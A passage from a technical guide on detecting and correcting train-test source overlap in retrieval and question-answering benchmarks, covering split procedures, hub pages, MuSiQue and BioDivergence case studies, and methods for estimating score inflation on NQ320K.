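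When they split the original posts first and kept each group on one side of the split, the same MinHash search flagged only 0.37% of test records. They could not check for shared authors or discussion threads because the merged file no longer had that information. An overlap report should also list such missing checks, so that readers don't mistake them for clean results.

Boulila and colleagues also cite an earlier study of mental-health posts in which the average F1 across categories fell from about 0.96 to 0.67 once no original post contributed to both the training and test sets. Examples from rare categories were also no longer duplicated in the test data, which may account for part of the drop.

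### Different questions about the same thing

Templates create another kind of link that a question check can miss. *Auditable Strict-Parity Evaluation of Prerequisite-Graph Retrieval for RAG under Leakage Controls* tests whether systems can find what a student should learn before a given concept, called the target. For example, "What should I learn before recursion?" and "Which topics does recursion depend on?" are different strings but have the same target and probably the same answer.

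1Cademy's *Canonical Prerequisite Splits Are Heavily Templated*, a summary of the study, reports how much the original splits of its two datasets overlap. 1Cademy's *Residual Target Overlap on Question-Disjoint Prerequisite Splits (4 LB-Full, 16 MOOC-CS)* reports how many targets are still shared in new splits where no question appears in both the training and test sets.

| | LectureBank-Full | MOOC-CS |
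|---|---|---|
| Questions in the whole dataset | 1,421 | 1,016 |
| Original split: questions on both sides | 92 | 68 |
| Original split: targets on both sides | 80 | 60 |
| Split with no repeated question: targets on both sides | 4 | 16 |

Separating the questions removed most of the shared targets in LectureBank-Full but left more than a quarter of them in MOOC-CS. The study therefore added a stricter split in which no test target is also a training target.

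These counts are hard to interpret without the size of the original test sets. The 92 repeated questions are 6% of all the questions in LectureBank-Full, but if the test set were a tenth of the dataset, they would be about 65% of the test questions.

The stricter split also shows why a report should count distinct sources as well as questions. According to 1Cademy's *Bounded Held-Out Targets After Strictest Leakage Control (21 LectureBank-Full, 18 MOOC-CS)*, the split left only 21 distinct test targets in LectureBank-Full and 18 in MOOC-CS. The study lists results on 164 and 114 test items, so each target accounts for about six to eight items on average. If a system happens to do well on one concept, several answers improve at once, so the 164 items provide less evidence than 164 independent questions would. The study accordingly limits its conclusions to templated questions about prerequisites.

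### A model report

The table below continues the invented example of 1,000 test questions and two training datasets. The last entry is the most useful for checking the work, because readers can recalculate the other counts from it.

| What to report | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Test set | 1,000 questions; 2,500 uses of 2,200 distinct evidence passages |
| Training data checked | Dataset A for the retriever; A and B for the reader; the development set |
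| Training data not checked | Pretraining data of the reader's base model |
| Page matching | Loose address key; the strict key gives 410 shared-page questions instead of 430 |
| Passage matching | Containment of at least 0.4 on five-word shingles; 76% of accepted pairs correct in a hand-checked sample |
| Repeated questions | 0 exact matches; 12 paraphrases found and removed before the count |
| Fully seen, partly seen, unseen | 170, 230 and 600 questions |
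| Evidence not recorded | 0 questions |
| Passage with the final answer seen | 260 questions |
| Evidence passages seen | 700 of 2,500 uses (28%); 560 of 2,200 distinct passages (25%) |
| Questions that share a page | 430 |
| Questions that share an answer | 480 |
| Questions that share no evidence, page or answer | 390 |
| Distinct pages behind the unseen questions | 410 |
| Generated or rewritten records | 8,000 in dataset A, each traced to a recorded original |
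| Links that could not be checked | Shared authors |
| Breakdown | The three classes for each question type and each training dataset |
| Published file | One row per test question, with its identifier, its value of *s*, and the training records it matches |

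## Building test slices that share no source

An evaluator who finds shared sources can test on a **source-disjoint slice**, a set of test questions that shares no source page with the training set. An **evidence-disjoint slice** shares no evidence text with the training set. Either kind of overlap can occur without the other, so the safest slice excludes both.

Three procedures produce such a slice:

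| Procedure | What the evaluator does | When it fits | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter the test set | Keeps the trained system and drops the seen test questions | A finished system whose training data is known | A smaller and possibly unusual test set |
| Filter the training set | Removes training questions that rely on test pages, then retrains | Comparison with published results on a standard test set | Less training data, and a training run |
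| Split again by source | Redraws the training, development and test sets, then retrains | A new dataset, or a new release of an old one | Old scores are no longer comparable |

None of them removes pages from the index, which normally keeps the test pages so that the system can find them.

Filtering the test set takes by far the least work. If the system's answers are saved, the evaluator only has to rescore a subset of them. In the search-agent data from Huang, Hou and colleagues, dropping every development question that shares a page with training would leave 669 of 1,200 questions.

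Filtering the training set keeps every test question. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Chinese-Jev*, do this by giving official test material priority over candidate training data as they assemble data for a model that chooses between given answers. With 10 million training examples, they can lose some without much harm, but a small dataset may lose most of its training questions. The developer also has to start from a model that never trained on the dataset, because further training would not reliably erase what a model had already learned from it. Since a smaller training set can lower the score by itself, a fair comparison needs a second system trained with the same number of questions removed at random.

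### Why another random split does not help

Drawing a new random split is tempting because it is easy, but it leaves about as much overlap as before. Suppose a page supports *k* questions and the split sends each question to the test set with probability *t*, and otherwise to training. A test question about that page is unseen only if the other *k* − 1 questions also land in the test set, so

$$P(\text{seen}) = 1 - t^{\,k-1}$$

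If a random tenth of the questions is held out, a test question has a 90% chance of sharing its source page with a training question when that page supports two questions, and a 99% chance when it supports three. Reshuffling hardly changes the number of test questions that share a page with training, although it changes which ones do.

Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, found this pattern in a collection of 400,000 scanned pages that researchers use to test document classifiers. They searched the training set for copies and near-copies of test and validation pages, counting two filled-in versions of the same form as near-copies. They found at least one for 35.19% of test pages and 35.38% of validation pages. Both figures are lower bounds, since the search missed about one in six of the known pairs. Because the two figures are so close, Larson and Leach infer that the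 duplicates came with the collection rather than from an unlucky split, and that the only solution is to find and remove them. That is true if the split is random, but a split that keeps all copies of a page on the same side would also work, although the test set could then contain the same page several times.

### Splitting by page

If each question relies on only one page, the evaluator can split the pages at random and put each question in the same set as its page. In *SQuAD* (2016), Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues had crowdworkers write questions about Wikipedia articles. *NewsQA* (2016) reports that SQuAD has 107,785 questions from 536 articles, or about 200 per article, so a random split by question would put practically every article in both the training and test sets.

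FEVER is an early example of splitting by page. Annotators wrote claims by altering sentences from Wikipedia, and other annotators then looked for evidence without knowing which sentence a claim came from (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018, *FEVER*). The training, development and test sets were split so that no two sets have claims written from the same page (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018, *The Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task*). This split doesn't prevent the sets from sharing evidence pages, which is a weakness.

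However, the evidence may come from a different page, and that page may also support a training claim. *CFEVER* (2024) cites a finding that 87% of FEVER's claims need only one Wikipedia page. The other 13% need more than one, so at least some of their evidence comes from pages that the split was not based on. To make the test source-disjoint, the evaluator would have to split by evidence page instead.

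### Keeping linked questions together

When questions rely on several pages, dividing the pages at random between training and test sets does not work, because one question may cite pages from both. The solution is to treat the dataset as a graph in which every question and page is a node, and a link joins each question to the pages it cites. A connected group contains everything that can be reached from one question by following links. If each group goes entirely into one set, the two sets cannot share a page.

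Here is an invented dataset with ten questions and six pages:

| | Question | Pages cited |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | How tall was John Wilkes Booth? | Booth |
| 2 | Which reporter compared Booth's curls to a Corinthian capital? | Booth |
| 3 | When did the theatre where Booth shot Lincoln open? | Booth, Ford's Theatre |
| 4 | How tall was the Saturn V rocket? | Saturn V |
| 5 | How many stages did the rocket that launched Apollo 11 have? | Apollo 11, Saturn V |
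| 6 | When did the Golden Gate Bridge open? | Golden Gate Bridge |
| 7 | Who was the chief engineer of the Golden Gate Bridge? | Golden Gate Bridge |
| 8 | What is the capital of the country whose president Booth shot? | Booth, United States |
| 9 | Which currency does the country that launched Apollo 11 use? | Apollo 11, United States |
| 10 | How many states are in the country where the Golden Gate Bridge stands? | Golden Gate Bridge, United States |

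To find the groups by hand, start with question 1 and follow its links:

1. Question 1 cites the Booth page, which questions 2, 3 and 8 also cite.
2. Those questions add the pages on Ford's Theatre and the United States.
3. The United States page adds questions 9 and 10.
4. Those questions add the pages on Apollo 11 and the Golden Gate Bridge, which bring in questions 5, 6 and 7.
5. Question 5 adds the Saturn V page, which brings in question 4.

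All ten questions are in one group, so any split would leave at least one page shared between the two sides. The United States page connects them. Without it, the dataset would fall into three groups: questions 1, 2, 3 and 8 about Booth, questions 4, 5 and 9 about the Moon landing, and questions 6, 7 and 10 about the bridge. A page that supports so many questions that it links otherwise unrelated parts of a dataset is called a **hub page**.

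The two filtering procedures do not have to follow chains of links, because they delete questions. Suppose questions 2 and 7 were the test set and the other eight were in training. Filtering the test set would remove both test questions, since the training questions use both the Booth page and the bridge page. Filtering the training set would leave both test questions in place but remove questions 1, 3, 6, 8 and 10, leaving three for training.

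### What to do about a hub page

A large group is harmless if it fits in the training set. With 80% of the questions meant for training, a group that contains 70% of them can go there whole, and the smaller groups can supply the test. A hub needs attention only when too little remains outside its group. There are four main remedies, with these results in the example:

| Remedy | Training | Test | Dropped | Still shared |
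|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match the hub by passage | 1, 2, 3, 6, 7, 8, 10 | 4, 5, 9 | None | The United States page, but no passage of it |
| Discard the hub's questions | 1 to 5 | 6, 7 | 8, 9, 10 | Nothing |
| Reserve the hub for training | 1 to 5, 8, 9 | 6, 7 | 10 | Nothing |
| Accept some sharing | 1 to 5, 8, 9 | 6, 7, 10 | None | The United States page, through question 10 |

**Matching by passage** works when the hub's questions rely on different parts of the page. The top row assumes that the capital and the number of states are in the same paragraph and the currency is in another, so questions 8 and 10 stay linked but question 9 is no longer linked to them. An evaluator could also match the other five pages by passage, which would give more and smaller groups. This remedy is suitable if the main worry is that a reader has stored facts from a passage. It is less suitable if the worry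 is that a retriever or search policy has learned to favour certain pages, because training still rewards finding the United States page.

**Discarding the hub's questions** is simple but can change what the test measures. The three discarded questions each need two pages, while the two left in the test each need only one.

**Reserving the hub for training** usually loses fewer questions. The evaluator has to choose the test pages first, then drop any question that cites both a test page and the hub. This drops very few questions if most of the hub's questions cite nothing else. Moving all of the hub's questions into training instead would also put every other page they cite into training. Questions 8, 9 and 10 would add the pages on Booth, Apollo 11 and the bridge, and at most question 4 could then serve as a clean test question.

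**Accepting some sharing** makes sense when the strict remedies would leave too few test questions. The report should then mark the affected questions and give the score with and without them. In the example, it would give one score for questions 6, 7 and 10, and another for questions 6 and 7 alone.

Reserving the hubs for training is a good default. To find them, the evaluator can rank pages by the number of questions that cite them, remove the pages from the graph one at a time in that order, and stop when the largest group fits in the training set.

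Datasets with several pages per question often merge into one large group even without an obvious hub. In a graph with random links, such a group forms once the average page is linked to more than one other page. Real links are not random, but many datasets are far above this level. MuSiQue's 24,814 questions each combine two to four paragraphs but draw on only 7,676 paragraphs in all, so an average paragraph supports nearly eight questions.

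### MuSiQue's greedy split

*MuSiQue* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2021) joins single-step questions from five existing datasets into multi-step questions. For example, "Who succeeded the first President of Namibia?" combines "Who was the first President of Namibia?" with "Who succeeded Sam Nujoma?" The same single-step question can appear in many multi-step questions, so checking only the final wording would miss most of the repetition.

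They counted two combined questions as overlapping if the questions shared any of three things:

- a single-step question
- the answer to a single-step question
- a paragraph that supports a single-step question

This is stricter than matching pages because two questions that both pass through "Northern Ireland" overlap even if they rely on different articles. It is also looser because it allows two questions to use different paragraphs of the same article.

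Their procedure had four steps:

1. **Limit reuse.** They allowed each linking entity, such as Sam Nujoma, in at most 25 combined questions, and each single-step question in at most 100. The aim was variety, but the limits also keep hubs from growing.
2. **Choose the training set.** A greedy program, which makes the best available choice at each step, looked for a set of the planned size that overlapped as little as possible with the remaining questions.
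3. **Delete what still overlaps.** They removed every remaining question that overlapped with the training set.
4. **Divide the rest.** They split it into development and test sets in a similar way.

They also kept the mix of source datasets similar across the three sets and controlled the share of questions with two, three and four steps. The final sets have 19,938 training, 2,417 development and 2,459 test questions. The training set shares nothing on the list with the other two sets, but the development and test sets may overlap slightly with each other.

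The greedy split works on a dataset with heavily linked questions because step 3 deletes some of them to break the links. Splitting by connected groups would keep every question but might leave none for testing. Trivedi and colleagues don't report how many questions they deleted, which would be useful to anyone planning to copy the method.

They tested the value of the split by comparing it with a random one, using training sets of the same size and development sets with the same mix of steps. The figures are answer F1 scores from 0 to 100.

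| What the model receives | Greedy split | Random split |
|---|---|---|
| The question and 20 paragraphs | 42.3 | 87.3 |
| The question and one selected paragraph | 32.0 | 85.1 |
| The paragraphs without the question | 3.4 | 69.5 |

The model in the bottom row scored 69.5 on the random split without seeing the question, so it must have learned which answers tend to go with which paragraphs. The two development sets contain different questions, but a difference in difficulty could hardly explain a rise from 3.4 to 69.5.

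Shared paragraphs may not account for all 45 points, because the random split also repeated single-step questions and their answers, and the experiment doesn't separate the three. MuSiQue also reuses its parts far more than a dataset of ordinary search queries does, so the effect elsewhere is probably much smaller.

The protection covers only MuSiQue's own training set. MuSiQue's questions are built from five datasets, including SQuAD and Natural Questions. If a system was trained on either of those two, its training data may include the single-step questions that make up a MuSiQue test question, and anyone evaluating it has to filter again for overlap.

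### BioDivergence's split by article

*BioDivergence* (Hossain, Jennifer and colleagues, 2026) replaces a weaker split with one based on connected groups. Its dataset, from June 2026, contains pairs of claims from biomedical abstracts. A model has to decide whether the claims conflict and, if so, whether a difference between the studies, such as the country or type of patient, explains the conflict.

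An earlier version removed duplicates only at the level of claim pairs. One abstract can supply many pairs, so the same articles appeared in both the training and test sets. Of the 2,500 test records, 93.6% had at least one article that also appeared in training, and 52.0% had both articles in training. The pair-level check also missed 201 pair identifiers that occurred in both sets.

They built the new split as follows:

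1. **Pool the data.** They combined the old training, development and test sets, 12,500 records in all.
2. **Remove duplicate pairs.** They found 635 repeated identifiers, 591 of them with conflicting labels. They kept labels from a language model over labels from simple rules. This left 11,865 records.
3. **Link the articles.** Each article became a node, and each claim pair a link between two articles. This is a shorter form of the question-and-page graph, possible because a record cites two articles.
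4. **Assign whole groups.** Within each of five biomedical fields, they placed every connected group in a single set, aiming for 70% of records in training and 15% in each of the others.

The new sets share no article, claim or pair. They contain 10,183, 840 and 842 records, which is 86%, 7% and 7% instead of the planned proportions. This may be because large groups could not be divided, or because the development and test sets are limited to records labelled by a language model.

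Hossain and colleagues compared a model trained on the dataset with Mistral-7B, an open language model they did not train on it. The F1 scores below are for conflicts explained by a difference between the studies.

| | Old split | Split by article |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model, F1 | 0.521 | 0.401 |
| Mistral-7B, F1 | 0.502 | 0.389 |
| Trained model, accuracy | 58.8% | 69.3% |
| Mistral-7B, accuracy | 58.8% | 55.2% |

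The trained model's F1 fell by 12 points, which Hossain and colleagues attribute to the loss of shared articles. But Mistral-7B, which was not trained on those articles, fell by 11 points, so most of the drop probably comes from the change in test records. The two drops differ by less than one point, which is smaller than the standard deviation of 1.7 points between training runs on the new split.

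The trained model's accuracy rose by more than 10 points on the new split, while Mistral-7B's fell by more than three. The new training set is larger and no longer contains repeated pairs with conflicting labels, and either change could have contributed to the trained model's gain. The new split is clearly the better test, but these results are weak evidence of how much the old overlap raised accuracy.

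### What can go wrong

**The slice becomes too small.** BioDivergence's test set shrank from 2,500 records to 842, and three rare types of conflict, each with at most seven test records before, disappeared from it. A smaller slice makes every score less certain, and a slice drawn from a few large groups may cover only a few topics. In the hub example, both clean test questions are about the same bridge. If retraining takes little compute, an evaluator can divide the groups into five sets and hold out each in turn, so that every question is tested once.

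Overlap is rarely even across a dataset, so removing it changes the mix of categories. In RVL-CDIP, 82% of the test pages in the "specification" category have a near-copy in training, compared with 4% of handwritten pages. Dropping every test page that has a near-copy in training would cut the share of specifications in the test set from 6.2% to 1.7%.

Questions that need several passages are also less likely to be unseen. If training used a random fifth of all passages and a test began with equal numbers of one-passage and four-passage questions, removing the seen questions would leave about two one-passage questions for every four-passage one, and the test would look easier. But unseen questions tend to come from pages that few people ask about, which may make them harder.

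The mix of question types alone can move a score by several points. MuSiQue's best model scored 57.9 on two-step questions, 47.9 on three-step questions and 28.1 on four-step questions, for an overall score of 49.8 on the development set. If that set had the same mix as the training set, where two-step questions are more common, the overall score would be about 54. An evaluator can adjust a filtered slice's score in the same way by scoring each question type separately and weighting the results by the original test set's proportions.

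Builders sometimes deliberately give the test set a different mix of verdicts from the training set. According to the FEVER shared-task paper, the team discarded claims until each of the three verdicts had 6,666 test claims, while 55% of the training claims are "supported". A model that has learned to favour that verdict will lose points on the test for reasons unrelated to the test's sources.

If developers clean only the test set, they may still choose settings using questions about pages the model saw in training, so the development set should also have its own groups of sources. *MRQA 2019 Shared Task* (2019), a reading-comprehension competition, did this for the datasets it used in both development and testing, dividing them so that no text supported questions in both parts.

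**Many systems add passages after the split, and these can come from the other side of it.** MuSiQue is a mild example. After the split, Trivedi and colleagues gave each question up to 18 distractors (paragraphs meant to mislead the model), drawn from the supporting paragraphs of the whole pool of single-step questions. A test question's distractors may therefore include a paragraph that supports a training question, even though no training question shares the test question's own evidence. A training question's distractors may likewise include test evidence, which the model would then read during training.

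Generated training data carries a greater risk. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Cite Pretrain*, trained models to name the sources of their answers from memory. They divided one dataset of scientific papers into 853 for training, 95 for development and 300 for testing, with no shared titles. But this split applies only to the last stage of training. In an earlier stage, they trained the models on the whole collection, along with questions and answers that another model had written about it. That is reasonable for their purpose, since a model can't cite a paper from memory if it was never trained on it. But it would invalidate the split in a test of how well a system handles new sources.

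Changing how a program cuts pages into passages can also undo an evidence-disjoint split. If the split is a list of passage numbers, those numbers may refer to different text afterwards. Storing the page identifier and the passage text avoids this.

### Checks before using a slice

These checks take much less time than retraining, and an evaluator should run them on the final files instead of trusting the program that made the split:

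1. **Count shared pages again.** The count should be zero under the loose address key, for every dataset that trained any part of the system and for the development set.
2. **Search for copied passages.** A person should read the closest pairs. Wang and colleagues' screen for near-copies deliberately keeps pairs that differ in a number or a negation, which is sensible when comparing questions. In evidence, a passage with one changed number may still give away every other fact. Their screen also covers only the test text available when it runs, so test questions added later need a new search.
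3. **Plant some overlap.** The evaluator can add a few dozen training questions to a copy of the slice, with altered addresses and lightly edited passages, and see how many the first two checks find.
4. **Count the sources.** The report should give the number of questions, pages and connected groups, and the share of questions in the largest group.
5. **Compare the mix.** Question types, topics and the number of passages per question should be close to those of the original test set, or the report should give weighted scores.
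6. **Run a control system.** This is a system that never trained on the dataset. If it scores much lower on the slice than on the full test set, the slice is harder for reasons that have nothing to do with overlap. For a retriever, BM25 can serve as the control.
7. **Publish the lists.** Other people need the question identifiers, page identifiers and passage hashes to repeat the first two checks, which they should do whenever the training data or the passages change.

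## Estimating how much of the score came from shared sources

Once an audit has sorted the test questions into seen and unseen, the evaluator can score each group separately. For any measure that averages over questions, the full score *S* is a weighted average of the two results:

$$S = w\,S_{\text{seen}} + (1-w)\,S_{\text{unseen}}$$

Here *w* is the share of test questions that are seen. Partly seen questions can have a third term of their own.

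Inflation, the part of the score that depends on having trained on the test questions' sources, comes only from seen questions, so

$$\text{inflation} = w\,(S_{\text{seen}} - S^{0}_{\text{seen}})$$

where *S*⁰ is the score that the same seen questions would get from a system trained without their sources. The evaluator can measure everything in this formula except *S*⁰. The cheapest estimate of *S*⁰ is the score on unseen questions, a control system improves on it, and retraining measures *S*⁰ almost directly.

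### Seen and unseen pages in NQ320K

NQ320K is a version of Natural Questions for testing retrievers. It has 109,739 Wikipedia pages, 307,373 training questions paired with their pages, and 7,830 test questions with one correct page each. *Learning to Tokenize for Generative Retrieval* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2023) divides the test questions by whether the correct page also has a training question. The correct page has one for 6,075 test questions, so *w* is 0.776. The other 1,755 count as unseen because their pages have no training question.

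The table combines results from Oussaidene and Boughanem with results from *DOGR* (Lu, Dong and colleagues, 2025). Both papers took most of the older systems' figures from earlier work. The scores are top-1 recall, the percentage of questions for which the retriever ranks the correct page first.

| Retriever | How it finds a page | All | Seen | Unseen | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | Matches keywords, with no training | 29.7 | 29.1 | 32.3 | −3.2 |
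| Dense Passage Retrieval | Compares vectors | 50.2 | 50.2 | 50.0 | +0.2 |
| GTR-base | Compares vectors, after far more pretraining | 56.0 | 54.4 | 61.9 | −7.5 |
| GENRE | Writes the page's title | 55.2 | 69.5 | 6.0 | +63.5 |
| NCI | Writes a numeric identifier | 66.4 | 69.8 | 54.5 | +15.3 |
| PDMR | Writes one of several text identifiers for the page | 67.6 | 70.1 | 59.0 | +11.1 |
| GLEN | Writes a learned identifier | 69.1 | 72.5 | 57.6 | +14.9 |
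| DOGR | Writes keywords, then compares vectors | 70.2 | 72.6 | 61.9 | +10.7 |

For NCI, the identity gives 0.776 × 69.8 + 0.224 × 54.5 = 54.2 + 12.2 = 66.4. Seen questions contribute 54.2 of the 66.4 points, but most of those points are not inflation, because a system that had never trained on these pages would still find many of the pages.

The identity is also a quick way to catch mistakes in published tables. Lu and colleagues list another generative retriever, DSI-QG, at 63.1 overall, 68.0 on seen questions and 32.3 on unseen ones. By the identity, those last two scores would give 60.0 overall. The 32.3 is BM25's score, which someone apparently copied into the wrong row. Oussaidene and Boughanem list 45.9 for unseen questions, which fits the overall score of 63.1.

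An overall score can hide two opposite results. *Learning Multiresolution Relevance for Hierarchical Generative Retrieval* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested four generative retrievers from recommendation and product search on NQ320K, training them only on the original question-page pairs, with no machine-written questions for the other pages. The table gives top-10 recall, the percentage of questions with the correct page among the first ten results, and includes BM25's figures from Oussaidene and Boughanem.

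| Retriever | All | Seen | Unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| TIGER | 53.7 | 68.9 | 1.3 |
| MERGE | 54.2 | 69.3 | 2.1 |
| CaLIR | 56.5 | 72.7 | 0.5 |
| RARS | 61.2 | 74.1 | 16.5 |
| BM25 | 60.3 | 59.8 | 61.9 |

RARS leads BM25 by 14 points on pages with training questions and trails it by 45 points on pages without them, although the two score about the same on the full test.

RARS and CaLIR have the same trained weights here. The only difference is that RARS adds a bonus to the scores of pages whose text matches the question. The bonus raised recall by 1.4 points on seen questions and 16 points on unseen ones. Unseen questions are less than a quarter of the test, yet they account for 3.6 of the 4.7 points that RARS gained overall. Testing only on seen questions would have shown little benefit from the new scoring.

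### Correcting the gap with a control system

The gap between seen and unseen scores would equal the inflation per seen question only if both groups were equally hard. They rarely are.

BM25, a keyword search method used here as a control, scores 29.1 on seen questions and 32.3 on unseen ones. It never trained on the dataset, so familiarity with the sources cannot explain the difference. The seen questions are therefore slightly harder, at least for keyword search, and the raw gap between a trained system's scores on the two groups understates the inflation.

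Subtracting the control's gap from the system's gap corrects for this. For NCI, that gives 15.3 − (−3.2) = 18.5 points. Multiplying by *w* gives an estimate for the full score, 0.776 × 18.5, or about 14 of NCI's 66.4 points.

| Retriever | Gap | Gap minus BM25's gap | Estimated inflation of the full score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense Passage Retrieval | +0.2 | 3.4 | 3 |
| GTR-base | −7.5 | −4.3 | −3 |
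| DOGR | +10.7 | 13.9 | 11 |
| PDMR | +11.1 | 14.3 | 11 |
| GLEN | +14.9 | 18.1 | 14 |
| NCI | +15.3 | 18.5 | 14 |
| GENRE | +63.5 | 66.7 | 52 |

The estimates are large for generative retrievers and close to zero for the two dense retrievers, which fits the earlier account of how each type stores a collection. GTR-base's estimate is negative, but training on a page is unlikely to make it harder to find, so an error of three or four points is probably normal for this method.

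The correction assumes that whatever makes one group harder lowers the system's and the control's scores by the same number of points. This assumption can fail for three common reasons.

**Questions that are hard for the control may not be hard for the neural retriever.** BM25 relies on words shared between the question and the page, while a neural retriever can match a question to a page that uses different words. DocT5Query, which adds machine-written questions to each page before a keyword search, scores 35.1 on seen questions and 48.5 on unseen ones. Using it as the control would raise NCI's estimated inflation from 14 points to 22. It would be a fair control only if the model that wrote its questions had never been trained on Natural Questions.

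**Points may be the wrong scale.** BM25's seen score is 90% of its unseen score. If the extra difficulty also lowered NCI's score by a tenth instead of by 3.2 points, *S*⁰ would be 49.1 and the inflation about 16 points. The choice of scale matters little here but can matter a lot when the control scores far below the system.

**A published score for the control may come from a different set-up.** Zhang and colleagues list BM25's top-1 recall on NQ320K as 15.1%, about half the 29.7% in the table above. Differences in the indexed text or the software could explain the gap. An evaluator should run the control on the same index and questions instead of copying its score from another paper.

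The best control is often the system itself before training on the dataset, because it shares most of the trained system's strengths and weaknesses. A copy trained on another dataset with different sources is also a good control, because it has been trained on the task.

### When an untrained model has the same gap

In *Our Own Jev*, for example, the control removes the apparent inflation. Of the 56 held-out sessions that overlapped with training, half were in the training data with two of their three labels, and the other half had the same summary as a different training session.

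Without them, the trained judges scored 1.5 to 3.8 points lower. Since *S* − *S*_unseen = *w* × gap, and *w* is 56/200, or 0.28, these drops correspond to gaps of about 5 to 14 points. On the question of whether a session was coding work, the untrained model's gap was 15.8 points (83.9% against 68.1%). Subtracting that from the trained judges' gaps on the same question gives about −10 to −2 points, which shows no sign of inflation.

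However, a ceiling effect can also produce a negative difference. The smaller trained judge scored 85.0% on this question, and the published drops imply that it scored between 89% and 95% on the overlapping sessions. The untrained model already got 83.9% of the overlapping sessions right, so training had less room to improve the score there.

The share of errors that training removed is a fairer comparison when scores are near the ceiling, but here it is inconclusive. If the judge's drop was 1.5 points, training removed about 31% of the errors on overlapping sessions and 48% on the others. If the drop was 3.8 points, the figures are about 68% and 41%, and overlap may have helped. The untrained model's gap of 15.8 points also has a margin of error of about 12 points, because only 56 sessions overlapped. *Our Own Jev* therefore doesn't show whether overlap inflated the score.

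### Pages that enter training through generated questions

Many generative retrievers also train on machine-written questions about every page in the index, so a page can be "unseen" in NQ320K and still have been part of training. For these retrievers, the score gap between seen and unseen pages measures the benefit of training on real questions about a page, but leaves out the benefit of training on the page at all.

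Sun and colleagues measured the difference by also training models with the unseen pages left out entirely. Top-1 recall on unseen questions fell from 62.5% to 34.2% for their own system, GenRet, and from 54.5% to 15.5% for NCI. Using 15.5% instead of 54.5% raises NCI's estimated inflation from 14 points to about 45, assuming its score on seen questions would have stayed the same.

The relevant figure depends on how people will use the system. For a company that can generate questions for every page and retrain before each release, it is the 54.5%. If new pages arrive daily and the model stays fixed, the 15.5% is closer to what users will experience.

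Oussaidene and Boughanem ran the reverse experiment with PDMR, keeping the generated questions and removing all the real ones. Before they added PDMR's final training loss, its top-1 recall on NQ320K was 66.7% with the real training questions and 53.6% without them. This 13-point drop is close to the 11 points in the table above, although the two figures measure slightly different things. Real questions also teach a model how people phrase questions, which helps on every page.

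MS MARCO, a collection of web pages and Bing queries, is a good comparison because its test set shares far fewer pages with training. In Sun and colleagues' version, 807 of 5,187 test questions (16%) are seen, compared with 78% in NQ320K. Oussaidene and Boughanem used a collection with the same number of pages and test questions. Adding the real training questions raised PDMR's recall on it from 29.7% to 33.3% when each question was paired only with the best-matching passage of its page. When each question was paired with every passage, recall fell to 27.2%.

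One would expect a smaller benefit if much of the gain on NQ320K came from shared pages. But web pages also mix more subjects than Wikipedia articles do, and Oussaidene and Boughanem think this makes some training passages poor matches for their questions.

### Retraining without the shared material

Retraining gives the best estimate of *S*⁰ because it scores the same questions with and without their sources in training. Zhang and colleagues ran an early version of this test on NQ320K. They removed the training questions for 50,000 of the 109,739 pages and retrained five generative retrievers on the remaining 173,447 questions. Each part of the collection had 3,915 test questions. The table shows top-10 recall.

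| Retriever | Identifier | Ordinary training, all questions | Half that kept its training questions | Half that lost them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCI | Numbers | 85.2 | 88.2 | 14.3 |
| GENRE | Title | 75.6 | 86.9 | 18.7 |
| Ultron | Web address | 85.4 | 89.1 | 38.3 |
| MINDER | Titles, generated questions and phrases | 86.9 | 90.7 | 41.5 |
| TSGen | A set of words from the page | 88.9 | 90.0 | 65.4 |

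If the two halves are about equally hard, removing the sources lowered NCI's score by roughly 71 points and TSGen's by roughly 24. The smaller training set can't explain these drops, because every retriever did better on the half that kept its questions than it had on the full test.

The exact figures should be treated with some caution. Both halves have the same number of test questions, so a retriever's combined score should be the average of its scores on the two halves. That average is 77.7 for TSGen and 51.3 for NCI, but the published combined scores are 70.0 and 54.9. The retrievers may have searched different sets of pages in the separate and combined tests. That would not reverse a difference as large as the one between 14.3 and 65.4.

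A crossover design would remove the need to assume that the halves are equally hard:

1. Divide the seen test questions into sets A and B, keeping questions that share a source together.
2. Train one system without any training question that shares a source with A.
3. Train a second system without any training question that shares a source with B.
4. Score both systems on every question in A and B.
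5. For each question, subtract the score of the system that lacked its source from the score of the system that had it.

The average of these differences is the inflation per seen question, and multiplying it by *w* gives the inflation of the full score. Each question is compared with itself, so difficulty cancels out. If A and B have similar numbers of related training questions, the amount of training data cancels out too. For example, if the average score on seen questions is 62% with their sources in training and 57% without, and 75% of the test is seen, the inflation of the full score is 0.75 × 5 = 3.75 points.

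Pulici and colleagues apply the same principle on a small scale by swapping adapters. Two extra training runs may cost too much for a large model, but running them on a smaller model from the same family can at least show whether the effect is large. Confirming a difference of a point or two also takes several runs with different random seeds.

An evaluator can instead start from clean training data and add known amounts of overlap. Fröbe, Akiki and colleagues (2022) did this with repeated questions in *How Train-Test Leakage Affects Zero-shot Retrieval*. Researchers often train retrieval models on MS MARCO and a related log of 10 million queries, then test them on Robust04, a set of 250 search topics about news and government documents. Fröbe and colleagues found near-duplicates of 69% of those topics in the training queries.

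They built training sets of 1,000 to 128,000 examples. One version had no leaked queries, another included a fixed number of near-duplicates of test queries, and a third included actual test queries with the documents people had judged for them. They trained each of five models five times on each set. The models reordered the top 100 results of a BM25 search. The scores below are nDCG@10, which measures the quality of the first ten results on a scale from 0 to 1.

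| Model and test | No leaked queries | Near-duplicate queries | Actual test queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| monoT5, Robust04 | 0.461 | 0.457 | 0.478 |
| monoT5, Common Core 2017 | 0.445 | 0.464 | 0.490 |
| monoT5, Common Core 2018 | 0.417 | 0.448 | 0.445 |
| KNRM, Robust04 | 0.194 | 0.214 | 0.309 |

Near-duplicates raised nDCG@10 in only 9 of the 15 model-test combinations. Only KNRM, the weakest model on most of these measures, had statistically significant gains, and two models got significantly worse on Robust04. The effect also shrank as leaked queries made up less of the training data. Fröbe and colleagues called the overall result reassuring.

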